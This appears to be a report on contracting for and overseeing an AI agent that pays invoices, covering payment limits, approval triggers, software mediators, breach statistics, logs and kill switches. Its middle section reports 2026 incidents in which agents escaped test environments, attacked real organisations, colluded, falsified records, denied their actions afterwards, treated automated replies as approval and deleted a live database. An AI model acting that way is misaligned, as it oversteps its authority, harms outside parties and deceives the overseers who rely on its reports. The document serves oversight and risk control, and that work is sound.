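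A manufacturer paying $120,000 a year may not get to negotiate any of these terms. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, says that even financial institutions may lack bargaining power with AI providers (GFMA, 2026). A customer that must accept standard terms can still restrict the agent's permissions and ask its bank to cap payments from the account. Those measures protect its money, but they don't give it a claim against the supplier if the agent goes wrong.

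### Calculating exposure

The parties can estimate how much the agent could pay out wrongly before anyone stops it by multiplying three numbers: payments per minute, minutes needed to stop the agent, and the largest payment it can make alone. With a limit of $10,000 per payment, the result is

30 × 20 × $10,000 = $6 million

The earlier figure of $2.4 million assumed an average payment of $4,000. The largest permitted payment is a better basis for setting limits, because a faulty or hijacked agent may make larger payments than average.

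Stopping the agent in ten minutes instead of 20 would halve the exposure from $6 million to $3 million. Lowering the payment limit to $5,000 would do the same, but people would have to approve many more ordinary invoices. A limit of $250,000 in any rolling hour would cut the exposure over the full 20 minutes to $250,000. An agent making $10,000 payments would reach that limit after 25 payments, or 50 seconds, and a slow response would then cost the manufacturer no extra money until the hour is up.

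The limit is rolling, meaning that it always covers the previous 60 minutes. If the count instead restarted at the top of each hour, the agent could pay $250,000 just before 11:00 and another $250,000 just after.

The agent can start paying again once earlier payments drop out of the 60-minute window. A fault that nobody noticed for ten hours overnight could therefore cost $2.5 million. The manufacturer could add a daily limit, or have the agent wait for a person whenever it reaches the hourly limit.

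The limit also delays legitimate payments. If 500 invoices averaging $4,000 fall due on the last day of the month, the agent could pay them in about 17 minutes at full speed. Under the hourly limit, paying the same $2 million would take most of a working day. A finance manager could raise the limit for that day, as long as the agent cannot raise it itself.

A limit on money does not limit every kind of harm. In 20 minutes the agent could send 600 wrong payments of $400 each, a total of $240,000, which would be within the limit but leave 600 recipients to contact. A maximum also does not prevent the agent from failing to pay anyone, and if many companies' agents shared that fault, it would harm vendors across a whole sector. To address this, the schedule could require an alert when, say, more than 5% of the invoices due that day remain unpaid.

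### Choosing approval triggers

An amount is the easiest trigger to write and to check. The FSB draft mentions human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. But an amount trigger doesn't catch errors in payments below the threshold. In the earlier example, the agent swapped two digits of an account number and sent the money to a stranger. If that payment was for $4,000, a $10,000 trigger would not have stopped it.

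A trigger based on novelty would probably have stopped it, because the agent had never paid that account. Other signs of novelty include a recent change of bank details and an invoice several times larger than the vendor's usual ones. This trigger produces many requests in the first few weeks, when almost every payment is new. It also misses errors that look familiar, such as paying a regular vendor twice.

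The FSB draft describes a related approach in which a person steps in when the AI's output has a low confidence score. Used alone, that would be risky for payments, because an agent's output may have a high confidence score even when the agent has misread an account number.

Reversibility is a good basis for an approval trigger because it depends on what the manufacturer can still do after a mistake. A queued payment may not need approval if someone monitors the queue, but an instant transfer does. The parties have to define "reversible" carefully. A bank may offer to ask the recipient to return the money, but the recipient can refuse, so the offer doesn't make the payment reversible.

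The effect on a person is often the most important consideration and the hardest to turn into a rule. An agent that refuses an insurance claim or rejects a job applicant may do serious harm without moving any money. The FSB's draft cites approving a health insurance claim as a case where accuracy may matter more than speed. The payment agent's records won't show that a late $3,000 payment means a self-employed welder can't pay the rent. But the manufacturer could mark its smallest vendors in the approved list and require a person's consent before the agent holds back a payment to them.

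These triggers work best together. The manufacturer might require approval for any payment that exceeds $10,000, goes to a new or recently changed account, or uses an instant transfer, and for any decision to withhold money from a small vendor. Each condition catches errors that the others miss but also adds requests that people have to read.

### The Financial Stability Board's final recommendation

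In June the FSB listed approvals among the steps that some financial institutions were already taking. In its final guidance in October, it went further and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also said more intensive oversight would be critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB leaves the exact conditions to each firm. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek trade report, lists what firms should consider when deciding how closely to oversee an AI system: its importance, risk, autonomy and complexity, and how well people can explain its behaviour.

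GFMA had urged the FSB in July not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that for low-risk work, automated controls and independent testing may be more sustainable than manual reviews that add nothing. Risk-based triggers partly answer this objection, since a firm can let an agent sort internal emails unsupervised and still require approval for a large transfer. But whoever rates the risk also determines how much checking is done, and a firm that wants fewer delays has a reason to rate it low.

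The FSB's October guidance also says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It drops the June draft's suggestion that firms, as they used more agents, should adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". That comparison is appealing because companies already know how to give a new clerk a spending limit and a supervisor. According to CNA, the FSB attributed its changes on agents to feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls involved.

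The new wording suggests two problems with comparing an agent to a clerk. A clerk with a $10,000 limit understands that sending a stranger 25 payments of $9,999 would defeat the limit's purpose, but an agent may treat all 25 as permitted because each is under the limit. An agent can also gain a new ability in an afternoon when someone connects another tool, whereas a clerk's abilities change slowly. ITPro reports that the Five Eyes agencies similarly warned that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

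Outsourcing contracts can still serve as a model. A supplier can promise that the agent's work will be as good as a competent clerk's, because that is a promise about results. But a schedule written for human staff usually leaves some gaps to common sense, and the parties to an agent contract have to fill more of those gaps in writing.

### When approval becomes routine

A person who approves hundreds of correct payments may stop reading them. The FSB draft calls this rubber-stamping and says oversight works only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

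Workload can make rubber-stamping almost unavoidable. At full speed the agent issues 1,800 payments an hour. If 5% of them trigger an approval, a clerk receives 90 requests an hour and has 40 seconds for each. If comparing an invoice with the purchase order and delivery record takes five minutes, the clerk can properly check only 12 an hour. To make the checks required by the contract feasible, the manufacturer has to hire more clerks, slow the agent down or narrow the triggers for approval.

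The FSB draft suggests looking into cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful clerk will approve about 99% of requests if 99% of them are correct. The manufacturer could learn more by planting ten faulty requests a month, which the software would never pay, and counting how many the clerk rejects. It could also record how long each decision takes, since a clerk who approves a $90,000 payment in two seconds has probably not opened the invoice.

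The parties also need to agree on what counts as an approval. Design Pty's *Response to Consultation*, a company's comment on the FSB draft, objects that the draft treats approval as a control without explaining how to create, prove and later verify an approval. It also warns of convincing impersonation. If the clerk can approve a payment by replying to an email, a fraudster may be able to do the same. A better record would include the clerk's secure login, the time, and the invoice and account details shown on the screen.

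Bristows says contracts should also address what happens when an approval step fails. If nobody answers a request, the safest rule for the manufacturer is to withhold the payment. That could leave a vendor unpaid because a clerk is on holiday, so the request should go to a second person after a few hours.

Approvals can also determine who bears a loss. The Mondaq update suggests that a supplier's indemnity might exclude actions that the agent referred to a person and the person approved. If a clerk clicks "approve" without looking, the approval provides no real check, and the manufacturer may also lose its claim. The manufacturer could ask for the exclusion to apply only where the approval screen was accurate. The indemnity would then still cover the error if the agent's summary showed the right vendor but the payment request contained the wrong account number.

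### Turning clauses into software checks

A supplier could put the $10,000 limit into the agent's instructions, but the model may not follow it. A fraudster can hide a competing instruction in an invoice, a trick known as prompt injection. A limit works more reliably in separate software that checks each of the model's payment requests before it reaches the bank.

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes how to build such software. Its "contracts" are true-or-false tests that a computer can run on one step of an agent's work or on the trace, which is the recorded sequence of steps. Unlike legal contracts, they have no parties and create no right to damages. A legal contract can require the supplier to run these tests, and a failed test can then serve as evidence that the supplier broke its promise.

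In the framework, each agent's capabilities define which services it may use, what range of values it may enter and how often it may act. A mediator, software outside the model, checks every proposed action against these capabilities. It can allow the action, block it or rewrite it, for example by turning a payment into a request for approval.

For the payment agent, the mediator would allow a payment of *x* dollars to account *a* only if all three of these conditions hold:

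*x* ≤ 10,000

*a* is on the approved list

*S* + *x* ≤ 250,000

where *S* is the total the agent has paid in the previous 60 minutes. If the model requests $12,000 for an approved vendor, the mediator sends the request to a clerk. If it requests $4,000 for an account with two digits swapped, the mediator blocks it. If the agent has already paid $249,000 in the past hour, even a correct $4,000 payment has to wait.

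Paduraru and colleagues also mention changing a value to fit the permitted range. That would be a poor choice here, because cutting a $12,000 payment to $10,000 would leave the vendor $2,000 short. The parties should therefore agree on each test and on what happens after a failure.

The mediator works only if the agent has no other route to the bank. If the agent holds the bank password, or can write and run code that connects to the bank directly, it can bypass the mediator. The mediator should hold the password, and the agent should be unable to change the mediator's settings.

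Other clauses need tests that look at several steps. The framework's "verify before acting" test requires a verification step shortly before any action that affects the outside world. Its "progress" test requires a measure of unfinished work to fall at least once within a set period, which could reveal that the payment agent has stalled. Some clauses, though, leave a good deal for people to judge:

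| Clause | Possible software check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pay approved vendors only | The account is on the list | Whether the list is correct |
| Verify each invoice before paying | The last five steps include a match with the purchase order | Whether the match was right |
| Keep payments moving | The backlog falls at least once every two hours | Why it has not fallen |
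| Do not withhold payment unreasonably | A person approves any delay of more than three days | Whether there is a good reason for the delay |
| Act reasonably | None that covers the whole duty | Almost everything |

"Act reasonably" is hard to translate into code because it contains no value for software to compare. Lawyers often choose such words on purpose, so that a court can later judge events that nobody foresaw. The parties can therefore keep the phrase and add specific checks for the cases they do foresee. They could also ask a second AI model whether each payment looks reasonable, but that model could also be wrong.

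An agent can also pass every test and still do its job badly. It might pay the wrong approved vendor an amount well below the limit. Paduraru and colleagues therefore propose counting broken rules separately from failed tasks. They give no experimental results for their method, so it is unknown how often their checks would prevent harm in practice.

The software can also differ from the written clause. An engineer might program the $250,000 limit to reset at the top of each hour, although the contract specifies a rolling hour. The agent could then pay $250,000 just before 11:00 and another $250,000 just after, which the software would allow but the schedule prohibits. Bristows says contracts need to settle who is responsible when an agent acts within its technical permissions but outside what the customer intended. The parties can state that the written schedule prevails and name the company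 that must program the limit correctly.

They can also attach test cases to the schedule and run them before launch and after every change. A payment of exactly $10,000 should go through, and one of $10,000.01 should go to a clerk. The software should convert a payment of €9,900 into dollars before comparing it with the limit. If the agent pays $250,000 between 10:50 and 10:59, the software should refuse a further payment at 11:01.

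## Checking whether agents stay within written limits

Test cases like these show whether the software enforces a limit, but not how often the agent will try to get past it. The contract can't prevent those attempts, because the agent isn't a party to it, and any claim for damages comes after the money is gone. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence of how the agent behaves, preferably before signing the contract.

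Most of the public evidence comes from tests of hacking skills, and in 2026 some of those tests went badly wrong. They are a poor guide to how often a payment agent will exceed its authority, but are more useful for learning what leads agents to do so and how long people can take to notice.

### Agents that left their tests

In early July OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Each agent's instructions allowed it to attack one practice target through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers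 share AI models and data. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues about how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code in Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also used the accounts of people who were not involved in the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI received an alert about other suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made this public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

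OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. In late May one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the same evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later.

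In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but through human error the test environment had a live connection. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. It had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts to look for more and found nothing else as severe. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April, so it stayed undisclosed for about three months.

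OpenAI (2026) describes a similar error at Irregular, a company that tests its models. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the website. The model had permission to attack the target but misidentified it. A payment agent could make the same kind of error during a rehearsal if someone left it connected to the real bank account, sending real money while following every instruction.

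Much less is public about the Australian case. In late September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports this in a sentence and doesn't explain what OpenAI had authorised, who discovered the intrusion or how long disclosure took. The case shows that an agent can reach a public body's systems without permission, but reveals little about why or how often this happens.

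### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published an incident along with the total number of test runs, so a rate can be calculated. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge in simulated networks, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI also gave the agents internet access to download tools, but did not say what they must not do online.

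Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
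|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The rate differs so much between models that a buyer whose agent runs on one of them should ask for that model's result rather than rely on the overall figure of 8%. Even a single model's result may rest on few runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's was one run in 35, which is too little data to tell whether its true rate is nearer 1% or 10%.

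General security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and AISI contained it within about an hour. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, and AISI's account was public by the next day.

An authority schedule can close gaps like the missing rule about internet use by forbidding whatever it doesn't list. However, agents can still break clearer rules. AISI later used a simulation with no connection to live systems to see whether agents would attack software outside the scope of a test. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI then tightened the instructions to restrict the agents to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated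 internet targets, according to Help Net Security.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A payment agent might likewise treat a clerk's out-of-office message as approval. The software that releases payments should therefore accept consent only from the approval screen, whatever the agent reports.

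An agent's own account of its actions is not enough to show that it stayed within its limits. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model sometimes took out-of-scope or prohibited actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that this happened in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models often failed to admit these actions when questioned afterwards.

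Records of an agent's actions may also need protection from the agent. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from the July attack contained actions the agents had falsified, all of them in small experiments. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so it relied heavily on AI agents to read them and warns that these agents made mistakes. For the manufacturer, the bank's payment record is better evidence than a log the agent can edit.

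### Why these rates don't carry over to ordinary use

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure everything the models could do. The agents had also been assigned to break into computer systems. A payment agent has a different job, and its model normally comes with those filters on. In the July attack, about 95% of the agents ran on the research model, which customers can't buy.

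In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. But that figure doesn't show how often the models still do it. A hundredfold drop could take an agent from 50% to 0.5%, or from 1% to 0.01%, and a deployer would regard those results very differently. OpenAI also ran the experiments itself, after an incident that had embarrassed it.

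AISI also cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation. It still thinks similar behaviour is possible outside one.

Switching the filters back on wouldn't solve the manufacturer's problem anyway, because they are designed to detect hacking, and an agent can split an invoice to stay under its payment limit without hacking anything.

The closest thing to a test on ordinary work is OpenAI's simulation of tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in 54,218 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour 34 times (about once in 1,600 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (about once in 740).

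In one of the more worrying flagged cases, Astra used a service's credentials to read staff messages. In another, it switched on every available action for a scheduled job and turned off the approval step for each. This second case is like a payment agent raising its own spending limit.

These figures come from tasks inside an AI company, which differ from accounts payable work, and the count depends on which actions OpenAI's review flagged. Published rates for agents that pay invoices or handle insurance claims under stated limits are hard to find, so a supplier that had measured its own agents' rate would have a selling point.

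OpenAI's and AISI's simulations also rank the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often. Both can be right, because coding tasks at work give an agent few reasons to attack a stranger, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to create a situation in which an agent might. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the researchers gave the model a summary of failed attempts before it proposed the attack. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks rather than attempts, so a weaker model could try just as often but score lower because its attacks failed.

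OpenAI shelved a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding it back was sensible, and the decision suggests that a provider can catch this kind of problem before it reaches customers. The test results also mean that a deployer can't assume each new version will keep to limits better than the last.

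OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It succeeded in all 12 attempts at AISI's hardest hacking test, again without the public version's safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model was told to hack in that test, so the result measures its skill, not its obedience, though greater skill makes any disobedience more dangerous.

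### How to read a breach rate

Suppose a supplier reports that its agent breaks a limit once in 10,000 actions. If the manufacturer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, the expected number of breaches is

2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 a day

or about one every five days. Over a year of daily use that comes to 73. The chance of at least one breach on a given day is 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or 18%.

The unit of a breach rate matters as much as the number. If the agent takes 20 actions to process an invoice, 2,000 actions a day cover only 100 invoices. One breach in 10,000 invoices would then mean one every 100 days, while one in 10,000 actions would mean one every five days. AISI's rates are per run, and a run can include many actions, so converting the 8% into a rate per action would be guesswork.

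A clean record may prove less than it seems to. If an agent breaks a limit with probability *p* at each action, and the actions are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* actions without a breach is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in 10,000, the agent has a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-action demonstration perfectly. Statisticians often set the highest plausible rate after a clean test at the value of *p* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

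| Actions tested without a breach | True rate could still be as high as | Breaches at 2,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 every five days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

The calculation assumes breaches are independent, but judging by the incidents, they often aren't. Most of the 19 actions in AISI's incident came from one sustained effort by one agent. In the July attack, over 90% of the agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined in. A rate of 73 breaches a year could therefore mean one every five days, or no breaches for months and then 73 in one morning. At 30 payments a minute, the payment agent could make 73 bad payments in under two and a half minutes.

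The effect of a breach also depends on whether anything outside the model blocks it. A supplier should report both how often the agent attempted a forbidden action and how often it succeeded. An agent whose 50 attempts were all blocked has not harmed the manufacturer yet, but the manufacturer's protection depends entirely on the block.

### Evidence to ask for before signing

A test against the manufacturer's own authority schedule is more useful than a general safety score. The agent supplier should run the agent with the same model version, instructions, tools and safeguards that the manufacturer will use, because changes to settings like these produced OpenAI's hundredfold difference. The manufacturer should receive the number of attempts, the number of failures and the definition of a failure. Help Net Security's report on GPT-6 Astra gives percentages without the number of runs, so a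 reader can't tell whether 6.3% means one run in 16 or 63 in 1,000.

The test should include jobs that the agent cannot finish within its limits. In OpenAI's July evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, although some of its agents did so even when they had what they needed to succeed properly. For the payment agent, an impossible job might be an urgent $12,000 invoice when the only clerk who can approve it is away. The agent should leave the invoice unpaid and message a second person.

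Other useful cases include:

- a vendor's email that claims the finance director has already approved a change of bank details
- an automatic reply to a request for approval
- a message from another agent asking for a payment
- a long run near the end of the month, when the hourly limit holds up hundreds of invoices

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task, so a five-minute demonstration would miss some of the risk.

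Testing on difficult cases also reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose one invoice in 200 presents a difficult case, and the agent never breaks a limit on the rest. If it handles 300 difficult test cases without a breach, it probably breaks limits in no more than 1% of such cases, or one in 20,000 invoices overall. The manufacturer would need to test 60,000 randomly chosen invoices without a breach to support the same estimate, which would take more than two years' work at 100 a day. The estimate from difficult cases is unreliable if the test cases are easier than the real ones or if the agent also breaks limits on routine invoices.

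The manufacturer should also ask the supplier to disclose any known cases in which the agent or its underlying model exceeded its authority, including during tests. The Anthropic breaches went undisclosed for up to three months, so a buyer who signed in June would have found nothing about them in the news. The supplier may not know either if its own agreement with the model provider doesn't entitle it to be told, but it could at least confirm in writing that it has asked the provider.

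If the supplier provides none of this, the manufacturer can still run a trial. The agent would process the manufacturer's real invoices for a month while separate software recorded each payment request without sending it to the bank. The agent would have fewer clues that it was in a test, and a clerk could compare its requests with what the company paid. The software should have no bank credentials, given what happened in the misconfigured evaluations. Twenty working days at 100 invoices a day would give 2,000 results. If none of them broke a limit, the true rate could still be as high as one invoice in 670, or about one breach every seven working days.

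## Monitoring, stopping and updating the agent

A trial tests one version of the agent on a few weeks of invoices. After the manufacturer signs the contract, the agent will process invoices unlike any in the trial, and the supplier will probably change the agent's model. From then on, the manufacturer depends on terms that work only if its staff read the logs, stop the agent when something looks wrong, find out what happened and decide when the agent may start again.

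### Logs that can reconstruct a payment

Suppose a vendor complains in March that it never received a payment due in January. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) offers a good test for the logs: whether they let the company reconstruct what the agent did and check that it stayed within its authority. For one payment, that requires:

- the invoice as the agent received it
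- the vendor's bank details and the payment limits in force at that moment
- the agent's instructions and the versions of its model and software
- every tool call, with its time and result
- any approval, with the clerk's name and what the screen showed
- the bank's own reference for the payment

The bank details an agent used for a payment are easy to leave out of the log. If a clerk corrected the vendor list in February, a January payment to the old account will look like the agent's mistake unless the log preserves the earlier entry.

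Logs are harder to follow when several agents share a job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, describes agents that approve payments together. Their logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which agent caused an error. Giving each invoice a reference number that every agent records would solve much of this problem.

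At 2,000 actions a day, recording every action by the payment agent would produce 730,000 log entries a year, and ASD warns that such material is often repetitive. IMDA advises companies to prioritize high-risk activities such as financial transactions. The manufacturer could keep full records of payments for several years and records of routine lookups for a few months.

The agent should have no way to edit its log. In another of ASD's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall's logs, because a malicious insider added that request to its instructions and its permissions allowed the deletion. ASD recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

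The contract can state that the manufacturer owns the records of its payments, but having a copy matters more. Baker Donelson's *Securing Your Interests in Your Cybersecurity Architecture*, a law firm's article on outsourced security, warns that a vendor may keep logs only briefly or require its consent before a customer can see them. Copying the logs to the manufacturer's own storage every day avoids both problems. Suppliers may object that full logs reveal their instructions to the model, which they regard as trade secrets. They could leave the instructions out of the daily copy, preserve them, and hand them over in confidence if there is an investigation.

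Logs kept for only 30 days are of little use in a dispute that starts a year later. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends agreeing on how long the agent's supplier keeps records, their format and how it delivers them, and on continued access for a reasonable time after the contract ends. JD Supra's *On the Fourth Day of Data… All is Calm, All is Bright?* notes that the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. An agent that pays suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so the manufacturer has to get its logs by contract.

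An audit right lets the manufacturer check things the logs probably don't record, such as whether the supplier tested its last update or which of the supplier's employees can change a payment limit. An auditor can inspect the settings, read the test results and check that the log is complete. *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Stoel Rives, suggests spending more negotiating time on independent third-party audits of both the developer and the deployer.

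A contract can allow audits in response to events instead of on fixed dates. Olga Mack, who runs a contract-data company, writes in Above the Law that some 2025 agreements tied audit rights to the system's behaviour or to material changes. For example, the manufacturer might have the right to an audit whenever errors exceed an agreed level, so the parties would need to measure errors.

### Performance measures and alerts

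Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes terms under which a supplier may have to pause or retrain a model whose results have drifted, even if the service is still available. Mayer Brown suggests measuring how many tasks the agent completes, how many it hands to people, how much of its work people have to redo, and how reliably it uses its tools.

The manufacturer needs one target for the agent's errors and another for the number of invoices it hands to clerks. With a target only for errors, the agent can meet it by handing over everything slightly unusual, and with a target only for handovers, it can guess at the unclear invoices.

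Monitoring also needs enough data to distinguish a real decline in the agent's performance from chance. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of invoices wrong and handles 2,000 a month. It will average 20 errors a month, but the number will vary. If 30 or more errors trigger a review, a normal month has about a 2% chance of triggering one. If the error rate doubles, the chance rises to about 96%.

Those figures assume that someone finds every error. A clerk who checks a sample of 200 invoices should expect to find two errors at the normal rate and four at the doubled rate. If four or more errors triggered a review, there would be a false alarm in 14% of normal months and no review in 43% of the months in which the rate had doubled. Combining several months of samples makes the result more reliable but delays the review.

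Suppliers will point out that some failures are the customer's fault. If the manufacturer's purchasing system is down for a morning, the agent cannot match invoices. Mayer Brown accepts that the contract should identify such dependencies, but would excuse the supplier for a missed target only if it reported the problem promptly, continued with unaffected work and showed that the problem caused the miss.

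Monthly figures come too late to catch a fault that spreads payments across strangers' accounts in minutes, so software also has to monitor the agent as it works. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls, with responses matched to the risk. The software could add a suspected duplicate invoice to a clerk's list for that afternoon, but after three blocked payments in ten minutes it could pause the agent until someone has checked what happened. If the agent tried to raise its own limit, the software could cut off its access to the bank immediately.

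The contract should name who receives each alert, including at night. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. in an inbox that a clerk opens at 9 a.m., the agent can keep making payments for seven hours before anyone reads it.

### A request to stop and a switch

Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that let the customer suspend the agent immediately, even if the supplier disagrees. Without such a right, the manufacturer has to reach the supplier's support desk, prove its identity and wait for an engineer, who may not agree that anything is wrong. Meanwhile, the agent can keep making payments up to its hourly limit.

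| | Request to the supplier | Switch the manufacturer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The supplier's staff | The manufacturer's staff |
| Likely delay | Minutes to hours | Seconds |
| If the supplier's systems fail | May not work | Still works if it cuts access to the bank |
| What it reaches | Everything the supplier runs, including assistant agents | Only access that the manufacturer controls |
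| Main danger | The supplier is slow or refuses | Someone stops the agent without good reason |

A pause button in the supplier's dashboard only sends a message to the supplier's servers, which may be part of the problem. A better switch makes the mediator, the software that checks payment requests, reject them all. The manufacturer should also be able to have its bank block outgoing payments from the account. It still needs the right to ask the supplier for a shutdown, because only the supplier can stop what runs on the supplier's systems.

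Any clerk on duty should be able to use the switch without a manager's permission. At 100 invoices in an eight-hour day, a mistaken stop of one hour delays about a dozen payments, while hesitating for an hour could cost $250,000. Restarting the agent can require a manager's permission. The contract should also say that stopping the agent in good faith is not a breach, and specify whether fees continue while it is off.

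Stoel Rives would give both sides the right to stop an agent immediately if it presents a safety risk, or at short notice if it crosses certain thresholds. The supplier's right to stop the agent can protect the manufacturer, since the supplier may see a fault at another customer first. But the supplier could also use this right to press for payment of a disputed bill, so the contract should limit the grounds for stopping.

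The manufacturer could test the switch that stops the agent every three months and after every update, because an untested switch may not work. During each test, the agent would send test payments to a dummy account, and the manufacturer would measure the time between pressing the switch and the last payment leaving. That time should replace the assumed 20 minutes in the calculation of how much money is at risk. At least one test should take place at night, when the person who knows the procedure is likely to be asleep.

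Stopping the agent leaves some payments half finished. The bank may have accepted a payment a second before the stop, while the manufacturer's accounts still show the invoice as unpaid. When the agent restarts, it sees the invoice marked as unpaid and pays it again. To prevent this, the mediator can attach a unique reference to each invoice and refuse a second payment with the same reference. Before the agent restarts, a clerk should also compare the accounts with the bank's records and decide whether to release or cancel any queued payments.

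The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a standard for Australian government agencies, calls for kill switches and rollback to the last known safe state. Rollback works for software settings and databases with good backups, but restoring the manufacturer's accounts to yesterday's version would not bring back money that had left the bank, and it would erase the record of where it went.

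While the agent is off, people have to pay the vendors. At the earlier estimate of five minutes per invoice, a day's 100 invoices take a little over eight hours, or one clerk's full day. The 500 invoices due at the end of a month would take about 42 hours. The manufacturer should decide beforehand which vendors to pay first, probably the smallest.

IMDA warns that staff could lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over more work. After two years, the clerks may no longer know how to handle an invoice that doesn't match its order. Having them process all invoices by hand for one day every few months would preserve the skill and show how long the work takes. Even a rehearsed plan may depend on hiring temporary staff, who would be scarce if many companies stopped their agents in the same week.

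### Incidents without an attacker

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* relates the founder's public account, which says nobody had requested or approved the deletion. The account describes an agent misusing its access and does not mention a hacker. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and fill the gap from sources such as emails and calendars.

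Smaller cases follow the same pattern. In August, ASD (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. This helped complete the user's task, but the user had not explicitly approved it and the agent could not undo it.

Many contracts require a supplier to report a "security incident", and a traditional definition covers unauthorised access to systems or data. A supplier could argue that an agent like the one at PocketOS had permission to use the database, so there was no incident to report. The customer would then learn of the loss only when its own systems failed.

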